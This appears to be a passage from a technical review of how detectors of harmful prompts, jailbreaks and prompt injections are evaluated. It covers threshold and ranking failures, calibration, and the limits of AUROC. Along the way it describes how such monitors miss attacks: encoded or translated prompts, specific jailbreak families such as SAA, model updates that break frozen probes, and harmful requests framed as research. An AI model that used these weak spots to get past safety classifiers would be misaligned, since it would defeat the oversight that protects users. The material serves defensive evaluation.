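The results are most informative when matching hateful and non-hateful tests are compared. Perspective classified both hateful and non-hateful swearing almost perfectly, so it does more than look for swear words. But it flagged nearly every statement that rejected hate, apparently because the hateful wording was still there. SiftNinja classified 96.2% of those statements correctly, but only because it flagged almost nothing. It also missed 97.1% of the hateful statements in the matching test.

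Overall accuracy on HateCheck was 63.2% and 60.2% for the two BERT models, 76.6% for Perspective and 33.2% for SiftNinja. Hateful examples make up 68.8% of HateCheck, so only Perspective did better than a rule that flags everything. The BERT models have the same design, but one was 71% accurate on examples that mention disabled people and the other was 37% accurate. Röttger and colleagues take such differences as a sign of how much the training data matters.

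They also warn that a good result on one of the tests shows only "the absence of a particular weakness". *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) illustrates both the tests' value and this limit. The team trained a detector on 11 public datasets with about 469,000 entries, and it scored only 60% on HateCheck. Annotators then wrote new entries to fool the detector, and the team retrained it after each round. From the second round on, half of the entries were earlier ones that annotators had changed just enough to reverse the correct label.

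After three rounds and about 31,000 new entries, the detector scored 95% on HateCheck. HateCheck was not fully independent of the training, because the annotators had worked from a list of known weaknesses similar to those it covers. In a fourth round, the annotators still fooled this detector with 27.7% of their entries, and its macro F1 on that round's test set was 0.76.

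## When a detector fails on new data, is the ranking or the threshold at fault?

Often both the ranking and the threshold are at fault, and a change in prevalence can make the drop look larger. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports enough figures for one detector to estimate how much ranking, threshold and prevalence each contributed.

### Splitting a drop in F1 into its causes

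The detector uses a language model's attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on the others. Luo and colleagues insert three learned vectors before the user's message in Llama-3.1-8B, then measure the last token's attention to them. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, turns these measurements into a score between 0 and 1.

Luo and colleagues trained the detector on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts from the BeaverTails dataset, then froze it. They tested it on held-out BeaverTails prompts, on reworded and translated versions of those prompts, and on WildJailbreak. For the last column below, they chose a new threshold using a labelled sample of the new data and changed nothing else.

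| Test prompts | AUROC | F1, old threshold (0.5) | F1, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, held out | 0.985 | 0.925 | 0.937 |
| Translated out of English and back | 0.987 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| Paraphrased | 0.858 | 0.734 | 0.769 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.850 | 0.559 | 0.664 |
| Translated into Chinese | 0.802 | 0.731 | 0.719 |
| Translated into French | 0.778 | 0.688 | 0.749 |

F1 fell by 0.37 and AUROC by 0.14 between BeaverTails and WildJailbreak. Luo and colleagues conclude that thresholds fail before rankings, but the two measures have different scales, so their drops can't be compared directly. The drop in AUROC means that the share of harmful-harmless pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 1.5% to 15%.

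The F1 figures seem to be macro F1. The BeaverTails test set is 77.5% harmful, and the Chinese prompts are translations of it, so flagging everything would give a harmful-class F1 of 0.87. A newly chosen threshold should give about that score or higher, but the F1 in the table is 0.719.

The share of harmful prompts affects macro F1, and the paper doesn't report it for its WildJailbreak prompts. The standard evaluation set is 90.5% harmful, which would lower macro F1 even if the detector's error rates stayed the same. To remove this effect, Luo and colleagues also weighted the examples so that each class counted for half, which raised the best possible F1 on WildJailbreak from 0.678 to 0.796.

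These results allow a rough split:

| Conditions | F1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Old threshold, WildJailbreak's own mix | 0.559 | |
| Best threshold, same mix | 0.678 | 0.12 (threshold) |
| Best threshold, balanced classes | 0.796 | 0.12 (prevalence) |
| Best threshold, balanced classes, ranking as good as on BeaverTails | about 0.94 | about 0.14 (ranking) |

The last row is an estimate, because Luo and colleagues give no balanced F1 for BeaverTails. The estimate assumes that the scores of harmful and harmless prompts follow bell curves of the same width. Under the same assumption, WildJailbreak's AUROC of 0.850 would give a best F1 of 0.77, close to the measured 0.796.

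By this estimate, the threshold, prevalence and ranking each explain about a third of the drop. The detector did not cause the prevalence part, and a new threshold can recover only the threshold part. Setting the threshold on the labelled sample recovered most of that part, giving an F1 of 0.664 out of a possible 0.678.

The split also depends on the order of the steps, because the best threshold for F1 changes with prevalence. Luo and colleagues found the best threshold on class-balanced BeaverTails, then applied it to class-balanced WildJailbreak. F1 was 0.790, only 0.006 below the best possible. The rise from 0.559 to 0.790 combines a new class balance with a change from the original threshold of 0.5.

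Other detectors had a more serious threshold problem in the same balanced comparison. One had an AUROC of 0.784 on WildJailbreak, but its F1 was 0.420 at its BeaverTails threshold, compared with 0.725 at the best threshold. Luo and colleagues also repeated the WildJailbreak test on four other language models. The ranking results varied across models, with AUROC ranging from 0.60 to 0.850, and Llama's was the highest.

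AUROC on the shifted data also depended on the final classifier. Logistic regression and XGBoost both scored about 0.98 on BeaverTails, but on the shifted data logistic regression averaged 0.55, compared with 0.75 for XGBoost.

Fomin found a smaller threshold effect in the leave-one-dataset-out test. With all predictions pooled, the best threshold was 0.01 instead of 0.5, but using it raised F1 only from 0.793 to 0.848.

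### Measuring calibration

A detector is calibrated if its stated probabilities match what happens. Of the prompts that it gives a 70% probability of harm, about 70% should be harmful. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions by confidence, the probability that the detector gives to the label it chose. ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group:

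ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in group b and N is the total. Suppose a detector's predictions fall into two groups. The first has 60 predictions with an average confidence of 95%, and 90% of them are correct. The second has 40 predictions with an average confidence of 70%, and 60% of them are correct. The detector's ECE is 0.6 · 0.05 + 0.4 · 0.10 = 0.07.

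A low ECE does not make a detector useful. If 10% of prompts are harmful and a detector gives every prompt a 10% probability of harm, its ECE is zero and its AUROC is 0.5.

Calibration slope measures whether scores are too extreme. It is the number b in this equation, which logistic regression fits to labelled data:

log-odds of harm = a + b · log-odds of the score

The log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)). For a calibrated detector, the intercept a is 0 and the slope b is 1. If b is between 0 and 1, the scores are overconfident. For example, with a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 0, a score of 0.99 corresponds to a 91% probability of harm. If the slope is zero, the fitted probability of harm is the same at every score. If it is negative, higher scores tend to go with harmless prompts.

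Platt scaling uses the same equation as a correction. Luo and colleagues fitted a and b on held-out BeaverTails prompts, then applied the same correction everywhere:

| Test prompts | AUROC | ECE before | ECE after | Slope before | Slope after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, held out | 0.985 | 0.045 | 0.009 | 0.545 | 1.019 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.850 | 0.366 | 0.146 | 0.508 | 0.994 |
| Translated out of English and back | 0.987 | 0.041 | 0.171 | 0.761 | 1.488 |
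| Translated into Japanese | 0.228 | 0.479 | 0.340 | −0.809 | −1.582 |
| Encoded in base64 | 0.507 | 0.708 | 0.283 | 0.016 | 0.030 |

The correction worked on BeaverTails and helped on WildJailbreak, where F1 rose to 0.667 without any WildJailbreak labels. The slope on WildJailbreak is now close to the ideal of 1, but ECE is still high. The slope shows only whether scores are too spread out, so it can be nearly ideal even when the scores as a whole are too high or too low. On the English prompts that had gone through translation, the same correction worsened scores that were already good.

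### Why recalibration can't repair a ranking

AUROC has only one column in the table because Platt scaling keeps the scores in the same order here. If g is any order-preserving correction, a threshold of g(τ) on the corrected scores flags the same prompts as a threshold of τ on the old ones. Such a correction therefore cannot produce a new combination of detection rate and false-alarm rate. It can move a threshold to a better place, which is enough for Case A but not for Case B.

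*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) attributes some detectors' poor results at very low false-alarm rates mainly to calibration. That explanation works if the old threshold gives the wrong false-alarm rate on the new data. The paper overlooks the case where the threshold already gives the intended rate, and only a better ranking can raise the detection rate.

The base64 and Japanese results show two kinds of ranking failure. Base64 rewrites text as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols, and the detector's ranking of the encoded prompts was no better than chance. Platt scaling lowered ECE by making the scores less confident, but the scores still carried almost no information about whether a prompt was harmful.

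The detector's ranking was reversed on the Japanese prompts. Reversing the scores would give an AUROC of 0.772, but a developer would need labelled Japanese prompts to discover this. The same change would ruin the detector's performance in English. Luo and colleagues attribute the reversal to the translation software, which made the Japanese prompts much more alike than the originals, and they do not treat the result as clean evidence about Japanese.

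### Test design: encodings and labels

When Luo and colleagues encoded only the harmful prompts, AUROC was 0.85 to 0.89 across base64 and two simple ciphers that replace each letter with another. It was 0.50 to 0.52 when they encoded the harmless prompts too.

In the first version, only the harmful prompts are encoded, so a detector can separate the classes by recognising the encoding. Luo and colleagues confirmed this with a statistic that uses no language model and measures only how varied a prompt's characters are. It separated encoded harmful prompts from plain harmless ones with an AUROC of at least 0.997, but scored 0.513 on unencoded prompts. A developer who ran only this version could conclude that the detector recognises harm in encoded text, when it would probably flag a harmless encoded message too. For the same reason, any rewriting of test prompts, including translation and jailbreak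 wording, needs to apply to both classes.

The labels must also match the claim being tested. A harmful prompt may not get a harmful answer, because the chatbot may refuse. Luo and colleagues added jailbreak wording to 100 harmful requests and checked which ones Llama answered harmfully. The detector still separated harmful from harmless requests fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.803. But among the harmful requests, it usually scored the 27 successful attacks below the 73 failures, giving an AUROC of 0.220 for predicting success.

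At a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts, the detector blocked 42.5% of the failed attacks and 14.8% of the successful ones, reducing the number of successful attacks from 27 to 23. The sample is small, and an automatic judge, Llama Guard 3, decided which attacks had succeeded, but a second judge gave almost the same AUROC. A high AUROC for harmful intent therefore doesn't show that a detector stops the attacks that work.

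### Threshold failures with the ranking intact

The clearest threshold failures come from an experiment in which the prompts stayed the same and the language model changed. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained activation probes on one version of a model and set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then ran the same probes on the next version with the threshold unchanged.

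| Update | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base model to chat version | 1.01% to 15.12% | 39.6% to 79.1% | 0.917 to 0.911 |
| Mistral-7B chat version, v0.1 to v0.2 | fell by about 95% | 73.8% to 36.5% | 0.978 to 0.973 |

The first update raised almost all the scores, so the probe caught more harmful prompts but flagged 15 times as many harmless ones. The second lowered them, so the probe missed most harmful prompts. Across 18 such tests, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of them and fell by at least half in one, but AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058.

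For the first group of nine tests, Shire and Kim scored stored harmless prompts with the new model and used those scores to choose a new threshold. This required no new labels and brought the average false-alarm rate back to within 2% of its target. The detection rate in the first example was then 35.1%, below the original 39.6%, so the update had also slightly worsened the ranking near the threshold.

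New prompts can cause the same problem without any model update. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that a threshold set on curated prompts may give a different false-alarm rate on real users' prompts.

*Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger improvement from lowering the threshold, but on weaker evidence. Its detector turns each prompt into an embedding and classifies it with decision trees. One family of 60 test prompts hid harmful requests inside harmless-looking structures. The detector caught none of them at the default threshold of 0.25 but all 60 at 0.03, with no reported false alarms among 2,000 harmless prompts.

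The published figures conflict on whether only the threshold failed. Ahmed and colleagues say that no harmless prompt scored above 0.027, in which case the ranking would be perfect and only the threshold would be at fault. But their precision and recall at the 0.25 threshold imply that more than 100 harmless prompts scored at least 0.25, while none of the 60 harmful prompts reached 0.07. AUROC for this family could then be at most about 0.95, and a threshold of 0.03 would wrongly flag at least 5% of harmless prompts.

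The reported scores for the harmful family are also inconsistent. Ahmed and colleagues say that most were between 0.019 and 0.023, but they report 100% detection at a threshold of 0.03, which would miss those scores. They chose the new threshold using the same 60 prompts on which they report its success. Lowering the threshold probably did help, since detection rose steadily from 33% at 0.06 to 100% at 0.03, but the effect on false alarms is unknown.

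For a new threshold to help, the scores must also be spread out. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tested a guard model that reasons before it answers, and 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1. Most prompts therefore had the same score as many others, and no threshold can separate prompts with identical scores. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the model kept only about a tenth of its detection rate.

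### A ranking failure with high confidence

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) produced a complete ranking failure by adding random noise to embeddings. They trained a logistic regression to detect toxicity from two Qwen language models' embeddings of 10,000 public comments, half of them toxic. The noise was supposed to imitate what happens when a developer updates the language model but keeps the old classifier.

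AUROC fell from 85% to about 50%, but mean confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. Of the wrong predictions, 72% had confidence above 0.8. ECE rose from 1.2% to 22.6% at the highest noise level. An operator who monitored only average confidence could easily miss the failure, and changing the threshold would not repair it.

Confidence stays high because of how logistic regression works. If w is the classifier's weights, b a constant and ε the noise added to the embedding z, the weighted sum behind the probability becomes:

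w · (z + ε) + b = (w · z + b) + w · ε

The probability depends on how far this number is from zero. Large random noise can push the number to the wrong side of zero, but doesn't particularly tend to leave it close to zero, where confidence is low.

A noise level of 0.02 turns an embedding by about 31°, not the roughly 1° that Sahoo and colleagues state. They add noise of that size to each of the embedding's 896 numbers, so the noise has a total length of about 0.02 · √896, or 0.6, while the embedding has a length of 1.

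They also report a collapse when every embedding shifts in the same direction by the same amount. This is hard to explain, because that shift adds the same constant to every score and doesn't change their order. Rescaling the embeddings afterwards, as they did, should make only a small difference.

Real updates do much less damage. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested frozen probes on two language models after 12 kinds of update. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered median AUROC by 0.002 to 0.006, while fine-tuning lowered it by 0.037 to 0.057.

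Some probes did much worse than the median. Across all updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 36% of harmfulness-probe tests but ended below 0.70 in only 4%. Duan recovered most of the loss by retraining probes on the updated models, so the models still contained the information, but the old probes no longer extracted it correctly. Sahoo and colleagues' experiment is best read as a demonstration that confidence can hide a ranking failure, not as an estimate of a typical update's effect.

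### How well are guard models calibrated?

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of nine guard models on 12 datasets. Average ECE on prompts ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the first Llama Guard. Many models were overconfident, and on one test set most of their predictions had 90% to 100% confidence. The same model's ECE also varied widely between datasets. Llama Guard's was 9.0% on OpenAI's moderation dataset and 68.1% on HarmBench, where every prompt is harmful and a confident miss counts fully against the model.

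WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% on a set of jailbreak prompts but an ECE of 34.9%, so a classifier can make good decisions even when its probabilities are poor. Overconfidence alone can't explain the high ECE. An F1 of 92.8% implies an accuracy of at least 86.6%, so overconfidence can add at most 13.4 points. The rest must come from underconfidence, meaning predictions that were correct more often than WildGuard's confidence scores implied. ECE combines both kinds of error and doesn't show which is larger.

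Expected calibration error (ECE) can hide an error that affects only one class. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested Prompt-Guard-2, a small detector of prompt attacks, on harmful instructions hidden in other text. ECE was 0.062 for all the prompts together but 0.907 for the attacks alone. The detector missed nearly all the attacks with high confidence, but the overall ECE was low because most of the prompts were harmless.

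Liu and colleagues tried to correct the probabilities without retraining the models. One method, temperature scaling, divides the log-odds by a constant, and a constant above 1 makes all predictions less confident. Temperature scaling lowered Llama Guard's average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts from 28.5% to 26.3% and WildGuard's from 14.4% to 14.0%.

Contextual calibration gives the model a blank prompt to see which label it favours, then corrects for that preference. Liu and colleagues found that it helped five of the six models they tested on prompts, but it raised WildGuard's average ECE to 24.1%. WildGuard gives a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction pushes all its scores strongly towards "harmful". ECE fell from 6.3% to 0.1% on HarmBench but rose from 19.8% to 39.0% on ToxicChat, where most prompts are harmless. With two labels, the method adds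 the same constant to every prompt's log-odds, so it moves the scores relative to the threshold without changing their ranking. Temperature scaling also preserves the ranking.

Newer guard models are not clearly better calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed*, which presents a competing model, reports an average ECE of 9.5% for Llama Guard 3 on seven datasets, 12.7% for the later Llama Guard 4, and 13.8% to 16.6% for three sizes of Qwen3Guard. Liu and colleagues used different datasets, so these averages do not show whether calibration has improved since 2024.

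## Does a high AUROC mean that harmful prompts are caught?

Not necessarily. AUROC can be read as the average detection rate over every false-alarm rate from 0% to 100%:

AUROC = ∫₀¹ TPR(f) df

Here TPR(f) is the detection rate at the threshold where the classifier flags a share f of harmless prompts. An operator who blocks flagged prompts can rarely accept blocking more than a few percent of harmless ones, so most of this average comes from thresholds that such an operator is unlikely to use.

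### How little of the curve an operator can use

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of Anthropic's detectors to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. Their final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a month-long trial. At the thresholds Kramár and colleagues chose, their probes wrongly flagged between 0.1% and 1.9% of ordinary short prompts. More than 98% of the ROC curve's width lies at higher false-positive rates.

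An operator can tolerate more false alarms if a flag only triggers a second check. The first stage of Anthropic's system, an activation probe, passed about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier.

Two detectors with the same AUROC can catch very different shares of harmful prompts at the same false-alarm rate. For example, a hypothetical Detector C scores 90% of harmful prompts above every harmless prompt and scores the other 10% at random. A hypothetical Detector D scores every harmful prompt just below the top 5% of harmless ones. Both have an AUROC of 0.95, but at a false-alarm rate of 1%, Detector C catches 90% of harmful prompts and Detector D catches none.

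AUROC does set a minimum for the detection rate. If the detection rate at a false-alarm rate of α is TPR(α), the area to the left of α is at most α · TPR(α) and the area to the right is at most 1 − α. It follows that:

TPR(α) ≥ 1 − (1 − AUROC) / α

At a false positive rate of α = 1%, an AUROC of 0.998 guarantees that the classifier detects at least 80% of harmful prompts, but an AUROC of 0.99 or less doesn't guarantee that it detects any.

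Detector D is an extreme case. If harmful and harmless scores follow bell curves of the same width, AUROC fixes the whole ROC curve:

| AUROC | Detection at 5% false alarms | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 57% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 75% | 50% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 83% | 58% |

Even with such well-behaved scores, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 misses half of the harmful prompts at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

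### Measures for low false-alarm rates

The simplest alternative is **TPR at a fixed FPR**. A developer sets the threshold so that it flags a chosen share of harmless prompts, such as 1%, and reports the detection rate at that threshold. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) made an influential case for this measure in privacy research in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, which studies attacks that guess whether a particular example was in a model's training data. One attack had a balanced accuracy of 60%, but at an FPR of 0.1% it identified none of the training examples. They also recommend plotting ROC curves on logarithmic axes, which give the range from 0.1% to 1% as much space as the range from 10% to 100%.

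**Partial AUROC** is the area under only the left part of the curve, up to a maximum false-alarm rate β. A perfect detector gets β and random scores get β²/2, so the raw number is hard to read. *Restricting datasets to classifiable samples augments discovery of immune disease biomarkers* gives a standard rescaling that restores the usual values of 1 for perfect and 0.5 for random:

standardised partial AUROC = ½ · [1 + (partial AUROC − β²/2) / (β − β²/2)]

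With β = 5%, Detector C scores 0.95 and Detector D scores 0.49. The *roc_auc_score* function in scikit-learn returns this version if a developer sets the *max_fpr* option.

*The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* warns that comparisons of partial AUROC can depend strongly on the chosen range and may lack the statistical power to detect real differences.

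### Why 5% is a lot of false alarms

If 100 of 10,000 prompts are harmful, a false-alarm rate of 5% produces 495 false alarms. A detector that catches 57 of the harmful prompts then raises 552 flags, of which only about 10% are correct. Catching all 100 would increase that share only to 17%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% and still catching 57 would increase it to 54%.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this argument about software that detects break-ins on computer networks. In its example, a network produces a million log records a day, of which 20 come from attacks. Even if the software flags all 20, it must wrongly flag no more than one in 100,000 harmless records for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits such systems more than the detection rate does,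 and expected staff to ignore alarms that were usually wrong.

### A threshold set on the wrong harmless prompts

The figures of 57% and 5% come close to real results for a detector called MTK. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested it along with three other detectors that use a language model's internal workings:

- **MTK** compares a prompt's activations at each layer with those of 800 harmful and 800 harmless reference prompts, then scores how unusual the pattern is.
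- **GradSafe** compares gradients, which show how the model's weights would change if it were trained on the prompt.
- **HiddenDetect** analyses the activations of several layers.
- A **linear probe** is a logistic regression trained on activations for MTK's reference prompts.

Their baseline was perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is under a language model. They ran all five on Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna, with twelve families of published jailbreak prompts.

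They first set each threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts, using 200 prompts from Dolly. These are the false-alarm rates at the same thresholds on harmless ToxicChat prompts, which come from real users:

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
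| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

With 200 prompts to set the threshold, chance alone could raise the false-alarm rate to about 9%, but most of the results are higher. The rate also exceeded 5% on WildChat in 19 of 20 combinations. When Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold on equally small samples of ToxicChat, the rate was lower than with Dolly, so the source of the prompts mattered as well as their number.

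Dolly prompts scored lower than real users' prompts, which made the thresholds too low. For MTK and the linear probe, one likely reason is that their harmless reference prompts include 300 from Dolly. That can't be the whole explanation, because GradSafe and perplexity don't use those references and had the same problem.

The low threshold also raised MTK's detection rate. On Llama-2, MTK caught an average of 96.5% of attacks across the twelve families with the Dolly threshold. After Tehabsim and colleagues reset the threshold on ToxicChat, average detection fell to 57.0%, with a false-alarm rate of 5.4%.

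Detection also fell in *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, where Punjabi adjusted the thresholds of five widely used detectors, including WildGuard and Llama Guard 4. At their default thresholds, the detectors flagged 5–92% of paraphrased harmless prompts. The new thresholds narrowed this range to 11–23%, but detection on a set of jailbreaks fell from 36–100% to 10–42%. The harmless prompts came from test sets designed to look harmful, so false alarms should be rarer on ordinary traffic.

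### High AUROC, low detection

With the threshold reset on ToxicChat, MTK's detection rate varied widely between families, and AUROC was a poor guide to it. These are six of the twelve families on Llama-2:

| Family | AUROC | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| IJP | 0.981 | 96.3% |
| AutoDAN | 0.969 | 93.6% |
| SAA | 0.942 | 11.4% |
| PAIR | 0.936 | 76.8% |
| Zulu | 0.902 | 3.4% |
| JailJudge | 0.895 | 54.8% |

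MTK has a slightly higher AUROC on SAA than on PAIR, but it caught almost seven times as large a share of the PAIR prompts. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.942 would mean a detection rate of about 73%.

Most SAA scores are bunched just below the threshold. Of the 500 SAA prompts, 57 (11.4%) scored above it, as did 27 of the 500 harmless test prompts. Lowering the threshold enough to catch all 500 SAA prompts would flag 11 more harmless prompts, raising the false-alarm rate from 5.4% to 7.6%.

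Every SAA prompt scores above at least 462 of the 500 harmless ones, which guarantees an AUROC of at least 0.924. Detection is still low because the few harmless prompts that outscore the SAA prompts are enough to reach the 5% false-positive limit.

On Llama-3, the scores were further from the threshold. The AUROC for SAA was 0.918, but MTK caught only 0.2% of that family at a false-alarm rate of 3.2%.

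The original SAA prompts all contain the same request, which might explain why their scores are so similar. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore built a version with 850 different requests. MTK caught 11.2% of these on Llama-2 and 0.7% on Llama-3, so its low detection rate was not limited to one request.

Other detectors had such gaps too. Of the 16 combinations of an internal detector and a language model, 11 caught less than 20% of at least one sizeable family on which AUROC was 0.85 or higher.

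A budget of 1% false alarms lowered detection much further:

| Detector and language model | Mean AUROC | Mean detection, 5% budget | Mean detection, 1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK, Llama-3 | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| Linear probe, Llama-3 | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| MTK, Llama-2 | 0.935 | 57.0% | 12.5% |
| Perplexity, Llama-2 | 0.574 | 25.2% | 17.1% |

The linear probe's 41.6% was the best result for any internal detector at this budget. MTK on Llama-3 had the highest AUROC but caught less than half as much. Perplexity on Llama-2 ranked prompts only slightly better than chance overall, yet it caught more than MTK on the same model. Perplexity detected every SAA prompt but few from most other families, so its average comes from a small group of attacks that it ranks extremely well.

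These averages give each family equal weight, although the smallest has only 19 prompts. They also don't compare the detectors fairly, since Tehabsim and colleagues had to adapt HiddenDetect and also had to adapt GradSafe on three of the models.

### Changing the reference prompts

MTK's results also depend on its reference prompts. On Llama-2, Llama-3 and Vicuna, SAA prompts had fewer harmful references near them than ordinary harmless prompts did. Tehabsim and colleagues tried to correct this by replacing 200 of the 800 harmful references with prompts resembling SAA. In a control run, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful prompts instead. Each time, they reset the threshold to give a 5% false-alarm rate.

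| Language model | SAA caught, control | SAA caught, SAA-like references | Other families caught, control | Other families caught, SAA-like references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.0% | 70.6% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 35.7% | 32.4% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 0.9% | 100% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

The new references fixed the SAA problem on Llama-3 and Vicuna but lowered detection of the other eleven families by six or seven points. On Mistral, they did not improve SAA detection, and detection of the other families fell sharply. Llama-2 was the only model on which SAA detection improved without detection of the other families getting worse. A developer who adds examples of a newly discovered attack therefore needs to retest the old attacks.

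Even the random choice of references can change how many harmful prompts are detected. When Tehabsim and colleagues drew new references for Mistral and kept the test prompts the same, SAA detection ranged from 0% to 100%. MTK's published settings use one random draw for each language model. Compared with 50 other runs, these draws ranked first or second by mean AUROC, so results from the published settings probably overstate the detector's performance.

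### The same pattern in prompt-injection detectors

In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) found similar reversals among prompt injection detectors. They fine-tuned language models of several sizes on the same 20,000 prompts and compared them with existing detectors on about 24,000 prompts from other sources.

| Detector | AUROC | Detection at 1% false alarms | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
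| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 6.6% |
| PromptGuard | 0.874 | 12.8% | 9.4% |
| PromptShield, 61 million parameters | 0.942 | 7.6% | 3.1% |
| PromptShield, 223 million parameters | 0.971 | 70.7% | 34.7% |
| PromptShield, 751 million parameters | 0.985 | 55.6% | 40.6% |
| PromptShield, 8 billion parameters | 0.998 | 94.8% | 65.3% |

The smallest PromptShield model has a much higher AUROC than InjecGuard but catches about a third as many attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate. The largest PromptShield model is best on every measure, but its AUROC of 0.998 doesn't show that it misses a third of attacks at a 0.1% false-alarm rate. This stricter threshold could still be the better choice. If 1% of prompts were attacks, 87% of the flags at this threshold would be correct, compared with 49% at the 1% false-alarm rate.

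Jacob and colleagues chose the thresholds using the test prompts, and say they should have used separate validation data. The table therefore shows how well each detector could perform with a well-chosen threshold. A threshold chosen in advance might miss the intended false-alarm rate, as the Dolly thresholds did.

### The case for keeping AUROC

A detection rate at one strict threshold can be very noisy. With 500 harmless test prompts, a 1% limit on false alarms allows only five, so a few unusual prompts can move the threshold a long way. MTK's jump from 11.4% to 100% on SAA depended on 11 prompts. Larger test sets reduce this problem, but AUROC is already steadier because it uses every harmful-harmless pair.

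Studies in other fields support this. *Beyond the Fold* (2026) tested detectors of facial movements on different splits of the same data. For six movements, F1 at a fixed threshold varied more than twice as much as AUROC did. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) compared six models on 156 datasets with different prevalences, and AUROC ranked the models more consistently than the other metrics did. This second result is a better argument against F1 than against TPR at a fixed FPR, because the latter doesn't depend on prevalence either.

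A stable metric can fail to reflect changes that matter to an operator. Mean AUROC stayed fairly stable when new reference prompts changed Mistral's SAA detection from 0% to 100%. Partial AUROC is a reasonable compromise because it averages over several thresholds but leaves out the irrelevant ones. *LeakBoost* (2026), a study of privacy attacks, reports it alongside TPR at a low FPR for this reason.

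AUROC also helps explain a low detection rate. At the 5% budget, MTK on Llama-2 caught 11.4% of SAA prompts, and HiddenDetect on Llama-3 caught none. HiddenDetect's AUROC for the family was 0.09, so it missed these prompts because it usually ranked them below harmless ones.

Tehabsim and colleagues call MTK's low detection rate an "operating-point failure". It differs from an ordinary threshold failure because the threshold already gives roughly the intended false-alarm rate. An operator who blocks every flagged prompt would need a detector that better separates harmful from benign prompts among the highest scores. But if flagged prompts only go to a second check, the operator could accept a false-alarm rate of 7.6%, at which the detector flags every SAA prompt in the test.

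## Do released guard models hold up on new prompts?

Released guard models often do worse on new prompts, but the size of the drop varies across published tests. Researchers who train their own probe can hold a dataset out of its training. A released guard model was trained on a large body of safety data, and outsiders usually don't know everything in it, so they often can't tell whether an existing dataset is new to the model. One way around this is to write new prompts.

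### A 57-point drop in accuracy

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Richard Young (2025) tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts. Public sources supplied 1,300: the JailbreakBench test set, two collections of jailbreaks, and ordinary conversations. The other 145 were new, and most put a harmful request in a respectable context, such as academic research or a company's security test.

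Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, 85.3%, but scored 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young concludes that generalisation should be the main measure of a guard model, and that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B may be a better choice than Qwen3Guard against new attacks.

However, about 62% of the public prompts were harmful, compared with 93% of the new ones. That difference alone can lower a model's overall accuracy, even if its error rate on each class stays the same.

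### Recalculating the detection rates

Qwen3Guard caught 90% to 91% of the harmful public prompts and 29% to 36% of the harmful new ones. Young does not report these rates, but they can be calculated from the published tables. The model classified 49 of the 145 new prompts correctly. Ten of the 145 were harmless and could account for up to 10 of the correct answers, so it caught 39 to 49 of the 135 harmful ones. It caught 767 of the 935 harmful prompts in the whole test, so it caught 718 to 728 of the 800 public ones.

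The same calculation works for the other eight models with published results for both groups. WildGuard's figures aren't exactly consistent with each other, so its ranges are approximate.

| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Detection rate, public | Detection rate, new | False-alarm rate, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% | 9% |
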